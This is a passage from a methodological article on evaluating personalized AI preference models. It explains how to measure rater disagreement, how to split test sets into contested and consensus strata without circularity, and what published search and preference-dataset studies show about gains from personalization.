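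Wu's experiment suggests that people can give good reasons for a choice they never made, which is a reason for caution about explanations. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses. On some trials, the next screen presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. One person had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, the same person praised it as "specific and accurate". The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were random, since the participants might well have made them again.

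### Agreement and correctness

Repeat judgments can't reveal a mistake that a rater makes every time. Someone who doesn't know when a treaty was signed will choose the wrong date today and again in three days, and so may everyone else on the panel.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people assess answers from language models, evaluators treated dense text and numerous references as signs of quality and missed factual errors. Suppose five raters all prefer a long, referenced answer that gives the wrong year to a short answer that gives the right one. The item belongs in the consensus stratum because the raters agree. Consensus loss can then be misleading, because it penalizes a personalized model for scoring the correct answer higher for some users.

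The evaluators in that study also gave different reasons for their scores when they were unanimous, so a 5–0 vote may depend on the particular pair of responses. If one rater preferred a response for its references and another preferred it for its length, a shorter answer with the same references could divide them.

A split vote on a factual question needs a check before the item is assigned to a stratum. In the pairs with planted errors, the vote looks contested, but most people who chose the worse answer would presumably switch if someone pointed out the wrong date. These items should go into a separate stratum for factual splits. They don't belong in the contested stratum, because the minority's preference isn't stable under correction, or in the consensus stratum, because the raters didn't agree. The majority isn't a safe guide to the right answer on these items, since three independent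 raters who are each right 76.8 percent of the time would choose the less accurate answer by majority on about 14 percent of pairs.

Some factual questions have two defensible answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. If people from Sabah and Sarawak consistently preferred the later date and others the earlier one, the item would be contested, and knowing where a user comes from would help predict their vote.

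Chua and colleagues also asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, instead of choosing a winner. On 79 percent of 107 prompts, at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority of the prompt's three raters. This is about what chance would produce, since participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would have given about 80 percent. Asking about acceptability is still a useful addition to a vote, because when raters split over which answer is better but accept both, a wrong prediction does the user little harm.

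A panel can also agree because it leaves out the people who would disagree. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the legal privileges of Malays and indigenous peoples. Overall, 49 percent supported keeping the privileges and 48 percent preferred equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73 percent supported the privileges, while 65 percent of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Three respondents drawn at random from the whole sample would all support the privileges about 12 percent of the time, compared with about 39 percent for three Malay respondents.

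For a chatbot that serves the whole country, an item on this subject belongs in the contested stratum, even if a panel of Malay raters is unanimous. Analyzing that panel's votes cannot reveal the problem, because it includes no votes from other groups. Researchers can only recruit more widely or limit the claim of consensus to people like the raters. This matters for existing datasets. HelpSteer2's annotators all lived in the United States. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings. The paper also attributes disagreement among mental health experts to their different professional frameworks, so a panel of experts from one school could be just as misleading.

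A test set should therefore record the result of a factual check separately from the vote. The result could be that A is correct, that B is, that both are defensible, or that the question has no checkable answer. A vote alone can't show this, because people judge several things at once. A rater may notice a wrong date in an answer and still prefer it because it is clearer. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical users about how they judge AI answers, and 92 percent named correctness, 59 percent clarity and 41 percent how well an answer fits their way of working.

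Replacing the vote with the checked answer would also be a mistake, because a personalized model's task is to predict what people choose. If researchers record both, they can measure accuracy against each. If a personalized model beats the shared model on users' choices but does worse on the checked answers, it has probably learned which users miss errors.

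## How to split a test set by disagreement

To score contested and consensus items separately, researchers need a measure of how much raters disagree on each item and a cut-off above which an item counts as contested. The same dataset can look mostly contested under one choice of measure and cut-off and mostly consensus under another.

### Measures of disagreement

The loosest rule counts an item as contested if anyone dissents from the majority. A stricter rule requires at least 30 percent of raters to dissent. Dong and colleagues applied both rules to three datasets:

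| Dataset | Users | Any dissent | At least 30% dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (simulated users with opposing tastes) | 6 | 100% | 98% |
| Personal-LLM (reward models acting as users) | 8 | 87% | 16% |
| TL;DR (annotators comparing summaries) | 5 | 49% | 27% |

Personal-LLM looks far more contested than TL;DR under the loose rule but less contested under the strict one. The majority vote matches one of its simulated users only 33 percent of the time, so at least 67 percent of its items are contested under the loose rule.

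Graded measures keep more of the information in the votes. The minority share is the proportion of raters who chose the less popular response. Entropy measures how unpredictable one rater's vote is. If a share p of raters chose A, entropy is −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). It ranges from 0 when raters are unanimous to 1 when they split evenly. Pairwise disagreement is the proportion of pairs of raters who chose differently.

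| Vote of five raters | Any dissent | At least 30% dissent | Minority share | Entropy | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | No | No | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 4–1 | Yes | No | 20% | 0.72 | 40% |
| 3–2 | Yes | Yes | 40% | 0.97 | 60% |

Minority share suits an evaluation based on accuracy, because it equals the headroom when raters are perfectly consistent. Entropy suits an evaluation based on the training penalty, because (with natural logarithms) it equals the lowest average penalty a shared model can reach on the item. Entropy rises steeply at first as the minority share grows, so a 4–1 vote has about three quarters of the entropy of a 3–2 vote but only half the headroom.

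When every item has two options and the same number of raters, all the graded measures rank items in the same order, so the cut-off usually matters more than the measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers are, reports results under several measures, including minority share and pairwise disagreement. Reward models' scores correlated at 0.33 with average human ratings over all examples. On four subsets of the most disputed examples, chosen by pairwise disagreement, the correlation ranged from 0.34 to about zero, depending on the subset's size.

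Minority share and entropy can rank items differently once raters may answer "no preference". Three votes for A and two neutral votes give the same minority share as three votes for A, one neutral and one for B, but the second set has higher entropy. Nobody in the first set prefers B, so that item isn't contested in the sense that matters for personalization. Counting only votes for the opposite response as dissent is safer.

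None of these measures separates stable disagreement from slips. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of single forced choices can do so. Repeat votes by the same raters can, through a simple subtraction:

stable disagreement = how often two different raters disagree − how often one rater disagrees with themselves

In the earlier example of a 70–30 split in true preferences with q = 0.9, two different raters disagree 45 percent of the time and a single rater contradicts themselves 18 percent of the time, a difference of 27 points. If everyone truly prefers A, both rates are 18 percent, so the difference is zero.

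Measuring this for each item is impractical. Saravanan and colleagues derive how many repeat votes guarantee a correct decision about every item. For 1,000 items, all at least 0.15 from the cut-off on a 0-to-1 scale, their formula gives more than 16,000 repeat pairs per item for 95 percent confidence. The guarantee is conservative, but no realistic budget covers close to that many. Researchers can instead sort items by ordinary votes, collect repeats on a sample, and apply the subtraction to each stratum as a whole.

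### Errors from small panels

Most datasets have three to five votes per item, a small sample of the people who might use a chatbot. If 90 percent of people would choose A, the probability that three raters all choose A is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the probability that all three choose B is 0.001. The other 27 percent of the time, the vote splits 2–1 and the item looks contested.

The size of this error depends on the panel and the rule. The next table gives the chance that an item counts as contested:

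| True split and rule | 3 raters | 4 raters | 5 raters | 8 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10, any dissent | 27% | 34% | 41% | 57% |
| 90–10, at least 30% dissent | 27% | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| 50–50, any dissent | 75% | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| 50–50, at least 30% dissent | 75% | 38% | 63% | 71% |

Under the any-dissent rule, a near-consensus item is more likely to count as contested when the panel is larger, because there are more chances to include a dissenter. The 30 percent rule mostly avoids this but misses many items on which people are evenly divided. The share of dissenters it requires in practice also varies with panel size, since one dissenter is enough on a panel of three but panels of four and five both need two. Readers can't see this variation in reports that give only the percentage.

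Errors of this kind can fill a stratum with the wrong items. If people split 90–10 on 80 percent of a test set and evenly on the other 20 percent, labels from three raters per item will make about 37 percent of the items look contested. Nearly 60 percent of those will be 90–10 items.

Small panels also make headroom look smaller than it is. Three raters can't split evenly, so on an item that truly splits 50–50, the average minority share is only 25 percent. Average pairwise disagreement is the same for any panel of two or more, so it is better for comparing datasets with different numbers of raters. With consistent raters, a dataset's average headroom is between half its pairwise disagreement and all of it.

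### Sorting items by the votes being predicted

A more serious error arises when researchers sort an item by a set of votes and then test a model on the same votes. If five raters choose at random between two responses, any model should be right 50 percent of the time. But a majority vote that includes the tested rater's vote will match that rater whenever at least two of the other four chose the same response as that rater, which happens 68.75 percent of the time (11/16). With three raters, the figure is 75 percent.

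Sorting items by how their votes split can make them appear to differ greatly in predictability even when they are all the same. If five raters vote at random on every item, the majority matches all five raters on items that split 5–0 but only 60 percent of raters on items that split 3–2.

Such sorting can also mislead when preferences are real. Suppose that every item truly splits 90–10, that all raters are perfectly consistent, and that a personalized model knows everyone's preferences. It beats the best shared model by 10 points on every item. If researchers define consensus items as those on which all five raters agreed, the personalized model gains nothing on them, because a unanimous vote contains no dissenters to predict. On the other 41 percent of items it gains 24 points. An evaluator would conclude that personalization helps on some items and not on others, when the items differ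 only in which raters judged them.

He and colleagues used items with three annotations each, and one of their baselines predicted the majority label of all three, including the label of the annotator under test. It was right 79.8 percent of the time when annotators judged harmlessness and 76.7 percent when they judged helpfulness. If the annotators had assigned the three possible labels at random, in the proportions they used overall, the baseline would still have been right about 72 and 71 percent of the time. Most of its apparent accuracy therefore comes from including the label it was meant to predict.

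He and colleagues examined the items on which an annotator disagreed with the majority, about a fifth of the total. A majority predictor scores zero on these items by definition, while their personalized method was right 36.7 and 36.0 percent of the time. They treat this as evidence of individual signal that no group-level predictor could supply, but the margin is small, since guessing among the three labels would be right 33 percent of the time. Their better evidence comes from swapping in other annotators' past judgments. The model scored 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness when it saw the right person's judgments instead.

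Splitting by agreement can still be informative when the split predetermines only the human score. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had the language model Claude 3 Sonnet judge whether one sentence follows from another, using items that five people had each labeled. The model's chance-corrected agreement with the human majority was 0.72 over one whole test set, slightly above the 0.70 among the people. On the 58 percent of items where all five people agreed, the model scored 0.83 and the people scored 1.00. Choosing only unanimous items guarantees the 1.00, so the gap overstates the model's disadvantage. But the model's labels played no part in the split, and it contradicted the unanimous label on 11 percent of these items, a weakness that the overall score did not show.

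### Keeping the tested vote out of the sorting

Researchers can avoid circularity by leaving out the rater whose vote the model is predicting. They measure disagreement among the item's other raters only, and repeat this for each rater in turn. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, uses a similar method to measure agreement. It compares each of an item's four human judgments with the most common judgment among the other three, and scores automatic judges against the same sets of three.

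A check on whether disagreement scores are stable has to remove votes item by item. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) studied how people judge whether a text or an image supports a statement, with 21 annotators labeling different subsets of the data. Removing one annotator entirely would have changed only some items and left them with fewer votes than the rest. The researchers instead removed one of the five votes on every item and recalculated disagreement from the remaining four. Their results were stable.

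The other method uses separate panels, with one group of raters sorting the items and the models predicting the votes of another. The two methods treat a lone dissenter differently, as the table shows for a 4–1 item when any dissent makes an item contested. In the last two rows, three of the five raters sort the item and the models predict the votes of the other two.

| Method | The dissenter's vote | The other four votes |
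|---|---|---|
| Sort by all five votes | Contested | Contested |
| Leave out the tested rater | Consensus, because the others voted 4–0 | Contested, because the others voted 3–1 |
| Separate panels, dissenter sorts | Not tested | Two tested, as contested |
| Separate panels, dissenter is tested | Consensus | One tested, as consensus |

Some dissenting votes belong in the consensus stratum, because a few people dissent even on near-consensus items. Leaving them out would make people look more predictable than they are. In the example where every item splits 90–10, both methods recover the correct gain of 10 points in each stratum.

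Leaving out the tested rater makes good use of existing data because every vote can serve as a test. But one item can belong to different strata for different raters, and the groups of votes being compared can differ in size and content. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when AI agents should ask before acting, compares each of three annotators with the other two on the scenarios where those two agree. According to the paper, these scenarios differ from one annotator to the next, so the range of the three results isn't a ceiling on how well anyone could agree.

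With separate panels, each item has one label for everyone, so researchers can publish the list and readers can judge whether the labels make sense. However, the votes used for sorting can't also be used for testing. Separate panels are probably the better choice for a new benchmark, while leave-one-out labels will usually work better for reanalyzing an old dataset with five votes per item.

The sorting panel also has to resemble the people whose choices the models predict. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analyzed ratings of artworks and found that most raters preferred one end of a scale from abstract to figurative, while 28 percent fell on the opposite side. When a different sample rated the same artworks, the opposing group was much smaller.

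### The procedure

The steps below assume a new test set. With existing data, researchers can start at step 4.

1. Choose the strata before scoring any model. With a separate sorting panel of five, a reasonable choice is consensus for 5–0, contested for 3–2, and a middle stratum for 4–1. When the tested rater is left out and four others remain, the equivalents are 4–0, 2–2 and 3–1.
2. Collect at least five votes on each item from people like the model's intended users. Vary which response appears first, and let raters say that they have no preference.
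3. Ask some raters to judge a sample of the same items again a few days later, to estimate how often they contradict themselves.
4. Check items that have a factual answer, and put factual splits in a stratum of their own.
5. Assign each tested vote to a stratum using only other people's votes.
6. Run both models on every tested vote and record the difference. It is +1 if only the personalized model is right, −1 if only the shared model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.
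7. Average the differences within each stratum to get its gain. Multiply each gain by the stratum's share of the votes, and check that the results add up to the headline gain.
8. Calculate a confidence interval for each stratum's gain from the paired differences. Do this by resampling users, so that all of one person's votes stay together. If many users judged each item, resample items too.
9. Repeat the analysis with a different cut-off and with one sorting vote removed from each item, and report any conclusion that changes.

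Step 7 relies on an identity. If s is the contested stratum's share of the votes,

headline gain = s × (gain on contested items) + (1 − s) × (gain on consensus items)

The same rule holds for any number of strata, even when the items are badly sorted, so the sum can only be used to check the arithmetic.

### A worked example

Suppose 50 users each make 20 comparisons, and a very large sorting panel has shown that 300 of the 1,000 comparisons are on contested items and 700 are on consensus items. On contested items, the shared model gets 165 comparisons right and the personalized model gets 201. On consensus items, the shared model gets 644 right and the personalized model gets 630.

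| Stratum | Comparisons | Average minority share | Shared model | Personalized model | Gain (95% interval) | Contribution to headline gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 300 | 45% | 55% | 67% | +12.0 (6.4 to 17.6) | +3.6 |
| Consensus | 700 | 8% | 92% | 90% | −2.0 (−3.6 to −0.4) | −1.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 19% | 80.9% | 83.1% | +2.2 (0.1 to 4.3) | +2.2 |

Contested items add 3.6 points to the overall score and consensus items subtract 1.4, for a net gain of 2.2. The 2-point loss on consensus items cancels almost two fifths of the benefit from the 12-point gain on contested items because consensus items are more than twice as common.

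The headline gain depends on the share of comparisons that are contested. With these two models, it would be 5 points if half were contested, zero if one seventh were, and −0.6 points if a tenth were. Someone who knows roughly how often users disagree in practice can put that share into the formula to estimate the gain for their own product, which they couldn't do from the headline figure alone.

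The intervals in the table come from the paired differences. They are calculated assuming that the personalized model corrects 57 of the shared model's errors on contested items and introduces 21 new ones, and that on consensus items it corrects 10 and introduces 24. Comparing the two consensus accuracies as if they came from different tests would give an interval from −5.0 to +1.0, which includes zero, so the loss would seem compatible with chance. Pairing removes the uncertainty about which items were hard, because both models are tested on the same items.

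The table's intervals are also optimistic because they treat all 1,000 comparisons as independent. If the personalized model has misjudged someone, it will probably make several errors about that person. With 14 consensus comparisons per user, a correlation of only 0.05 among each user's paired differences would widen the interval for the consensus loss to about −4.1 to +0.1, which includes zero. He and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each annotator as one data point and comparing conditions within annotators, but this leaves them with a small sample of 21 annotators per task.

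Real sorting panels are much smaller than the one in this example, and the error they introduce can hide a consensus loss completely. Suppose every contested item splits 55–45 and every consensus item 92–8, in line with the averages in the table, and that small separate panels sort them:

| Sorting panel | Gain on items sorted as consensus | Gain on items sorted as contested |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | −2.0 | +12.0 |
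| Three raters (3–0 or 2–1) | −0.3 | +6.3 |
| Five raters (5–0 or 3–2, with 4–1 separate) | −1.4 | +9.6 |

With three raters, about a quarter of the contested items end up in the consensus stratum, where their large gains offset the losses on true consensus items. The measured consensus loss almost disappears, even though the models' predictions haven't changed. Splitting by five raters' votes works better, mainly because the ambiguous 4–1 items get their own stratum, which shows a gain of 2.5 points. A paper that uses three raters and finds no consensus loss is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

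A useful report would contain the example's first table, with a row for every stratum, and state the rule that defines each one. It should also give:

- the number of users and items in each stratum, since 700 comparisons from 10 people are weaker evidence than 700 from 100;
- the number of sorting votes per item, and whether they include the tested vote;
- the accuracy of a majority vote that leaves out the tested rater, which estimates what a good shared model could achieve;
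- the rate at which raters repeated their own choices, if the researchers measured it.

Elangovan and colleagues print each stratum's share of the data beside its results, which lets readers recalculate the average for a different mix.

### When each item has one rater

Much real preference data has only one vote per item, because chatbot users judge answers to their own questions and nobody else sees those answers. The data doesn't show whether other people would have agreed, so the disagreement measure must come from somewhere else.

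One option is a model trained on other datasets to predict which items divide people. The best model that Zhang and colleagues tested for *Diverging Preferences* had an AUROC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2. If 30 percent of items are contested and researchers select the 30 percent with the highest predicted disagreement, about 44 percent of the selected items will be contested, and the rest will be consensus items. This assumes that the predictions for contested and consensus items follow bell curves of equal width. Picking at random would give 30 percent contested items.

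The predictions may work better at the extremes. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, by how divisive the model expected the answers to be, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, the answers differed over whether to comply or refuse, and in 8 the prompt was ambiguous. The predictions might be good enough for finding examples to study, but not for dividing a whole test set.

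Another option is to ask several language models to judge each pair and treat disagreement among them as a sign of disagreement among people. Ryan and colleagues filtered their benchmark this way, using five judges. The method costs little, but language models can be unanimous where people are divided. In *Diverging Preferences*, a language model judge declared a winner in 73.8 percent of the MultiPref pairs on which people diverged and 73.1 percent of those on which they agreed. Models can also disagree where people wouldn't, for instance over a hard calculation with one right answer. A shared model is likely to struggle with the same calculation, so its accuracy in the "contested" stratum will be low for reasons unrelated to taste, leaving a personalized model more errors to correct.

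The most reliable option is re-annotation, in which a new panel judges the same items. The new votes determine whether an item is contested. The original user's choice remains the test vote, so it doesn't affect how its item is classified. Collecting five extra votes on each of 1,000 items takes 5,000 judgments, but a weak predictor of disagreement can reduce that number. Researchers could re-annotate the 200 items with the highest predicted disagreement and a random quarter of the other 800, which would take 2,000 judgments. They would then give each item from the random quarter a weight of four. The predictor only affects which items are re-annotated, so its errors widen the confidence intervals but don't bias the result.

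Re-annotation has its own weaknesses. The new raters have to guess what a stranger wanted. They may also come from a different population, as Higashi's two groups of art raters apparently did. The items are often private conversations, which a company may be unable to show to anyone else.

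## Where measured gains come from

Headroom limits how much personalization can gain on an item. How much of that gain a real model achieves, if any, depends on what it can learn about each user, which only experiments can show.

Some experiments sort the items of one test set by how much users disagree about them, then compare the gains from personalization. Others compare overall gains between a dataset whose users often disagree and one whose users mostly agree. This second comparison is weaker evidence because datasets differ in many other ways, such as whether their users are people or simulations.

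### Personalized web search

One of the clearest splits within a single test set comes from web search. Dou and colleagues (2007) used 12 days of MSN search logs from 10,000 randomly chosen users in the United States. They learned about each user from the first 11 days and tested on 3,963 queries from the last. For each query, they re-ordered MSN's top 50 results for that user and checked whether the pages the user had clicked moved up or down. A clicked page earned one point in first place, half a point in fifth and a quarter in ninth. The final score was a percentage of the highest possible total.

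To measure how far users disagreed about a query, they used click entropy:

click entropy = −Σ P(page) · log₂ P(page)

P(page) is the share of the query's clicks that went to that page, and the sum runs over every page that anyone clicked. If nine clicks in ten go to one page and the rest to another, click entropy is 0.47. Click entropy can reach 2.5 only if people clicked at least six different pages.

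Two of the five methods tested used past clicks. One moved up pages the user had already clicked for the same query, and the other used clicks from the 50 users with the most similar interests. Over all test queries, they raised MSN's score from 69.5 to about 70.4, relative gains of 1.39 and 1.37 percent. On queries with click entropy below 0.5, the better method gained 0.37 percent, which was not statistically significant. On queries with click entropy of 2.5 or more, the two methods gained 23.7 and 23.4 percent. These comparisons include only queries submitted by at least three people, because a query from one person who clicked one page has zero entropy even if it is ambiguous.

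The other three methods built a profile of each user's interests from the topics of the pages they had visited, either over the whole period, in the current session or both. All three scored 1.3 to 3.9 percent below plain MSN overall and made results worse on queries with click entropy below 1.5. Above that, the long-term and combined profiles helped, although the long-term profile fell below plain MSN again at 2.5 and over, for reasons Dou and colleagues could not explain. To show how a profile can hurt, they give the example of a sports fan who searches for "office" and probably wants Microsoft's software, so moving sports pages up the list makes the results worse.

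The breakdown by repeated queries shows that the click-based methods needed direct evidence about the user, as well as disagreement, to produce a gain. Among queries where the user clicked something other than the top results, the method based on the user's own clicks raised the score from 45.7 to 59.5 when that person had submitted the same query before. Otherwise it had no past clicks to use and changed nothing. Judging by the averages, repeats made up only about 13 percent of these queries. Adding similar users' clicks made almost no difference on new queries (47.49 to 47.50).

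A preference model rarely has such direct evidence. It usually scores responses the user has never seen, so it has to infer the user's taste from their choices about other things, as the profile-based methods did. The 23 percent gain therefore shows where personalization can help, but it is a poor estimate of how much a preference model would gain.

The study has weaknesses as a test of disagreement:

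- Click entropy also rises when one person clicks several pages. If two people both click the same two pages, the entropy is 1, exactly as if they had each clicked a different one.
- The definition counts all clicks on a query, apparently including those on the test day. An unusual click would then help to place its own query in a high-entropy group.
- The comparison is with MSN's ranking. A shared ranking that used everyone's past clicks might have captured some of the gain.

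Dou and colleagues also report a gain of 3.68 percent on the queries where the user clicked something below the top results. They selected those queries using the same clicks that the methods are trying to predict. Re-ordering can't raise the score when a user clicked only the top results, so the remaining queries were bound to show a larger gain than the full set.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Personalized Web Search*, the journal version of the study, Dou, Song and colleagues built a model that predicts which queries will benefit from a given personalization method. Personalizing only those queries worked better than personalizing all of them.

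### Three preference datasets

The best-known evidence on preference models compares datasets. Dong and colleagues tested eight methods, most built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, on P-SOUPS, Personal-LLM and TL;DR. P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM have simulated users. In P-SOUPS, a language model wrote the responses to suit different combinations of the users' tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. TL;DR has pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, judged by people, and Dong and colleagues kept the five annotators who had made the most judgments.

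The next table shows each dataset's level of disagreement and the accuracy of models trained on its largest training set. The fourth column gives the lowest and highest share of a user's choices that a majority vote would match. The best personalized method on all three datasets jointly learns an embedding for each user and a set of common preferences.

| Dataset | Any dissent | At least 30% dissent | Majority vote matches | Shared model | Separate model per user | Best personalized method | Gain of best method |
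|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | 49% | 80% | 86% | +37 points |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | 74% | 86% | 88% | +14 points |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | 64% | 62% | 68% | +4 points |

Dong and colleagues report that the largest difference between methods is 36 percent, and they repeat that figure in the version published in November 2025. It matches the gap in the rounded results between the best method (86 percent) and a model that only receives the user's ID in its prompt (50 percent). On TL;DR, the methods hardly differ, scoring between 59 and 68 percent, except for one that retrieves three of the user's past choices and shows them to a language model. That method scored about 50 percent on every dataset.

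The order of the gains matches the order of the "any dissent" column but not the stricter one, on which TL;DR looks more contested than Personal-LLM. The TL;DR figures are hard to interpret because Dong and colleagues don't state how many of the five annotators judged each pair. At least 22 percent of the pairs must have had four or more votes, since one dissenter among three voters is a third of the votes. If all five people judged every pair, the two shares imply an average minority of 15 percent, which fits the majority-vote range. If the number of votes varied, the shares would partly reflect panel size, because a pair with two votes could only be unanimous or evenly split.

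### Room for personalization

Dong and colleagues attribute the gains to the room for personalization, which is the gap between the accuracy of a model that treats all users alike and the consistency of users' own choices. That consistency is 100 percent for simulated users, and they think it is probably no more than 90 percent for people.

The size of the gap depends on whether it is measured from the majority vote, which is close to the best any shared model can do, or from the shared model that Dong and colleagues trained. The table gives both, calculated from their figures. For Personal-LLM, the majority-vote figure comes from how often users dissent. Three or four of the eight users dissent on 16 percent of items, and one or two dissent on another 71 percent, so the average minority is between 15 and 26 percent of users.

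| Dataset | Room above the majority vote | Room above the trained shared model | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 41–49 points | 51 points | 37 points |
| Personal-LLM | 15–26 points | 26 points | 14 points |
| TL;DR | 3–9 points | 26 points | 4 points |

TL;DR and Personal-LLM have the same room for improvement over the trained shared model, although one gained 14 points and the other 4. Ranking the three datasets by their room for improvement over the majority vote gives the same order as ranking them by their gains, as the headroom formula predicts. On TL;DR, the trained shared model is about 20 points less accurate than the majority vote, and a better shared model could correct most of the errors behind that gap for everyone.

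The same comparison leaves the source of TL;DR's 4-point gain unclear. The best personalized model predicted 68 percent of choices correctly, while always predicting the majority's choice would have been correct more than 80 percent of the time. The second figure is slightly too high because the majority includes the vote of the person being predicted. But the personalized model falls so far below it that its whole gain could come from better predicting the preferences all five annotators shared.

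Three datasets can't establish a trend. If gains had nothing to do with disagreement, the two would still fall in the same order one time in six. Other differences between the datasets could also explain the result:

- Both datasets with large gains have simulated users, who never slip or change their minds. When the user is itself a reward model, a trained reward model only has to copy something similar to itself.
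- The P-SOUPS responses display the tastes that the users disagree about, so the differences are easy to detect. Two summaries of the same Reddit post probably differ in subtler ways.
- The datasets have six, eight and five users, and the largest training sets contain 50,000, 100,000 and 35,000 comparisons.

The gains on the two simulated datasets also came with lower scores on tests of safety and reasoning.

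Within each dataset, the amount of training data changed the gain a great deal even though the users and their disagreements stayed the same:

| Training comparisons | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +5 | +6 | −2 |
| 10,000 | +33 | +9 | +6 |
| Largest set | +37 | +14 | +4 |

The gains here are the points by which the best method beat the shared model. With 1,000 comparisons, a dataset on which users disagree about everything produced a smaller gain than Personal-LLM did. The choice of method mattered just as much. On P-SOUPS, the model that received the user's ID in its prompt never exceeded 51 percent with any amount of data. A small gain on a contested test set may therefore mean only that the method was weak or had too little data.

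Dong and colleagues also report accuracy for each of the eight Personal-LLM users, a comparison within one dataset that groups results by user instead of by item. The best method gained 22, 30 and 22 points for the three users whom the shared model predicted worst, and between zero and 10 points for the other five. Those three users account for nearly four fifths of the improvement. Separate models for each user were 2 and 5 points less accurate than the shared model for two of the users it had already predicted well.

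In the same results, the method of Poddar and colleagues has exactly the same accuracy as the shared model for each of the eight users, which looks odd. Either the method learned to ignore which user was asking, or someone copied the wrong row into the table.

### A split within one preference dataset

Few published studies split a single preference dataset by item. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) does so for 10,000 simulated users, half of whom put helpfulness first and half honesty. Its personalized model, also called CoPL, is based on the idea that people who liked the same responses probably have similar tastes. The model links users to the responses they chose or rejected, and builds each user's embedding from these links with as few as eight comparisons.

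The researchers were puzzled that the shared model did almost as well overall as the personalized ones, so they separated the test pairs on which the two groups agreed from those on which the groups disagreed.

| Model | Pairs the groups agree on | Pairs they disagree on | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 74.5% | 49.9% | 61.8% |
| Method of Poddar and colleagues | 72.7% | 50.3% | 61.1% |
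| CoPL | At most 74.5% | At least 53.7% | 63.8% |

The overall score is a weighted average of the scores on contested and consensus pairs, so the first row implies that about 52 percent of the pairs were contested. The limits for CoPL follow from the same weighting and from the results on consensus pairs, where only a method given the users' true groups beat the shared model. CoPL's overall gain of 2 points must therefore have come entirely from contested pairs, where it gained at least 3.9 points. Poddar and colleagues' method gained 0.4 points on contested pairs but lost 1.8 on consensus pairs, so it scored below the shared model overall.

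CoPL achieved only a small part of the possible gain. With two equal groups that have opposite preferences, knowing a user's group could add up to 50 points on contested pairs, or about 26 points over the whole test. A model trained separately for each group, on all of that group's comparisons, gained 2.7 points overall. Choi and colleagues suspect that their two-billion-parameter language model was too small to detect subtle differences in style between responses. With a seven-billion-parameter version, the gain from knowing the group rose to 4.8 points. On data like these, much of the difficulty is in recognizing the qualities of a response, and better information about the user won't solve that.

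The shared model also made many errors unrelated to personalization. It was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs where the groups agreed, even though one prediction is right for everyone on those pairs. Correcting those errors would have added about 12 points to the overall score, six times CoPL's gain.

Choi and colleagues also ran a version with four groups, each caring most about a different quality. The shared model's accuracy fell to 56.2 percent and CoPL's gain rose to 6.4 points. Both versions use simulated users and prompts from the same source, so comparing them is better controlled than comparing P-SOUPS with TL;DR. However, each user in the four-group version supplied 16 comparisons instead of eight, so greater disagreement is only part of the explanation.

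A model can score well above 50 percent on a test of personal preferences without personalizing. On *Personalized RewardBench*, reward models given no information about the user score far above chance. The paper attributes this to overlap between users' individual criteria and things almost everybody wants, such as a clear structure and practical advice.

### Gains for real people

The large gains above all come from simulated users. For real people, the study by Eldagla and colleagues is the most careful test of whether personal information adds anything, and on Community Alignment it added less than a tenth of a point. They made several further checks to see whether their method had simply missed the personal preferences:

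- They removed the penalty that keeps each user's personal part small. The personal parts still added nothing.
- They looked only at the users with the most data, 141 people with at least 200 comparisons each and 37 with at least 250. These users showed no gain either.
- They fitted the common part on 140 people and then adapted it to 60 new ones. With five comparisons from each new person, adaptation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and with more comparisons the difference shrank to nothing.

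In Dong and colleagues' test with simulated newcomers, the best method reached 83 percent with only 30 comparisons, while the shared model reached 74 percent.

Eldagla and colleagues also found no gains on PRISM, the collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, where each of 1,029 users had far less data. To check whether so little data could reveal any preference, they divided the users into two groups and altered the numerical representations of the responses to give the groups opposite, artificial preferences. Accuracy rose from 54 percent without this change to about 83 percent with it. Their method can therefore find a strong, simple preference in this amount of data, but people's real preferences may be weaker or take a form that it can't represent.

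The items were not sorted by disagreement, so an average gain of zero could hide a gain on contested items that was cancelled by a loss on consensus items. That is unlikely here because the reward fitted to each user was nearly the same as the shared one, so the two models must have made the same prediction on almost every pair. A large gain on either type of item would require their predictions to differ on many pairs.

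The result still doesn't show that personalization fails on contested items. Community Alignment's response pairs reflect different values and its users often choose differently, so the average headroom is probably not small. But some of the splits may come from users' mistakes and near-ties. If most of the disagreement were stable, the problem would be the method or what its representations capture.

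He and colleagues, by contrast, found a small gain among real annotators when their model was given each annotator's own past judgments. The evidence from real annotators is therefore one near-zero result and one small gain, from different tasks and methods.

### Disagreement in other judgments

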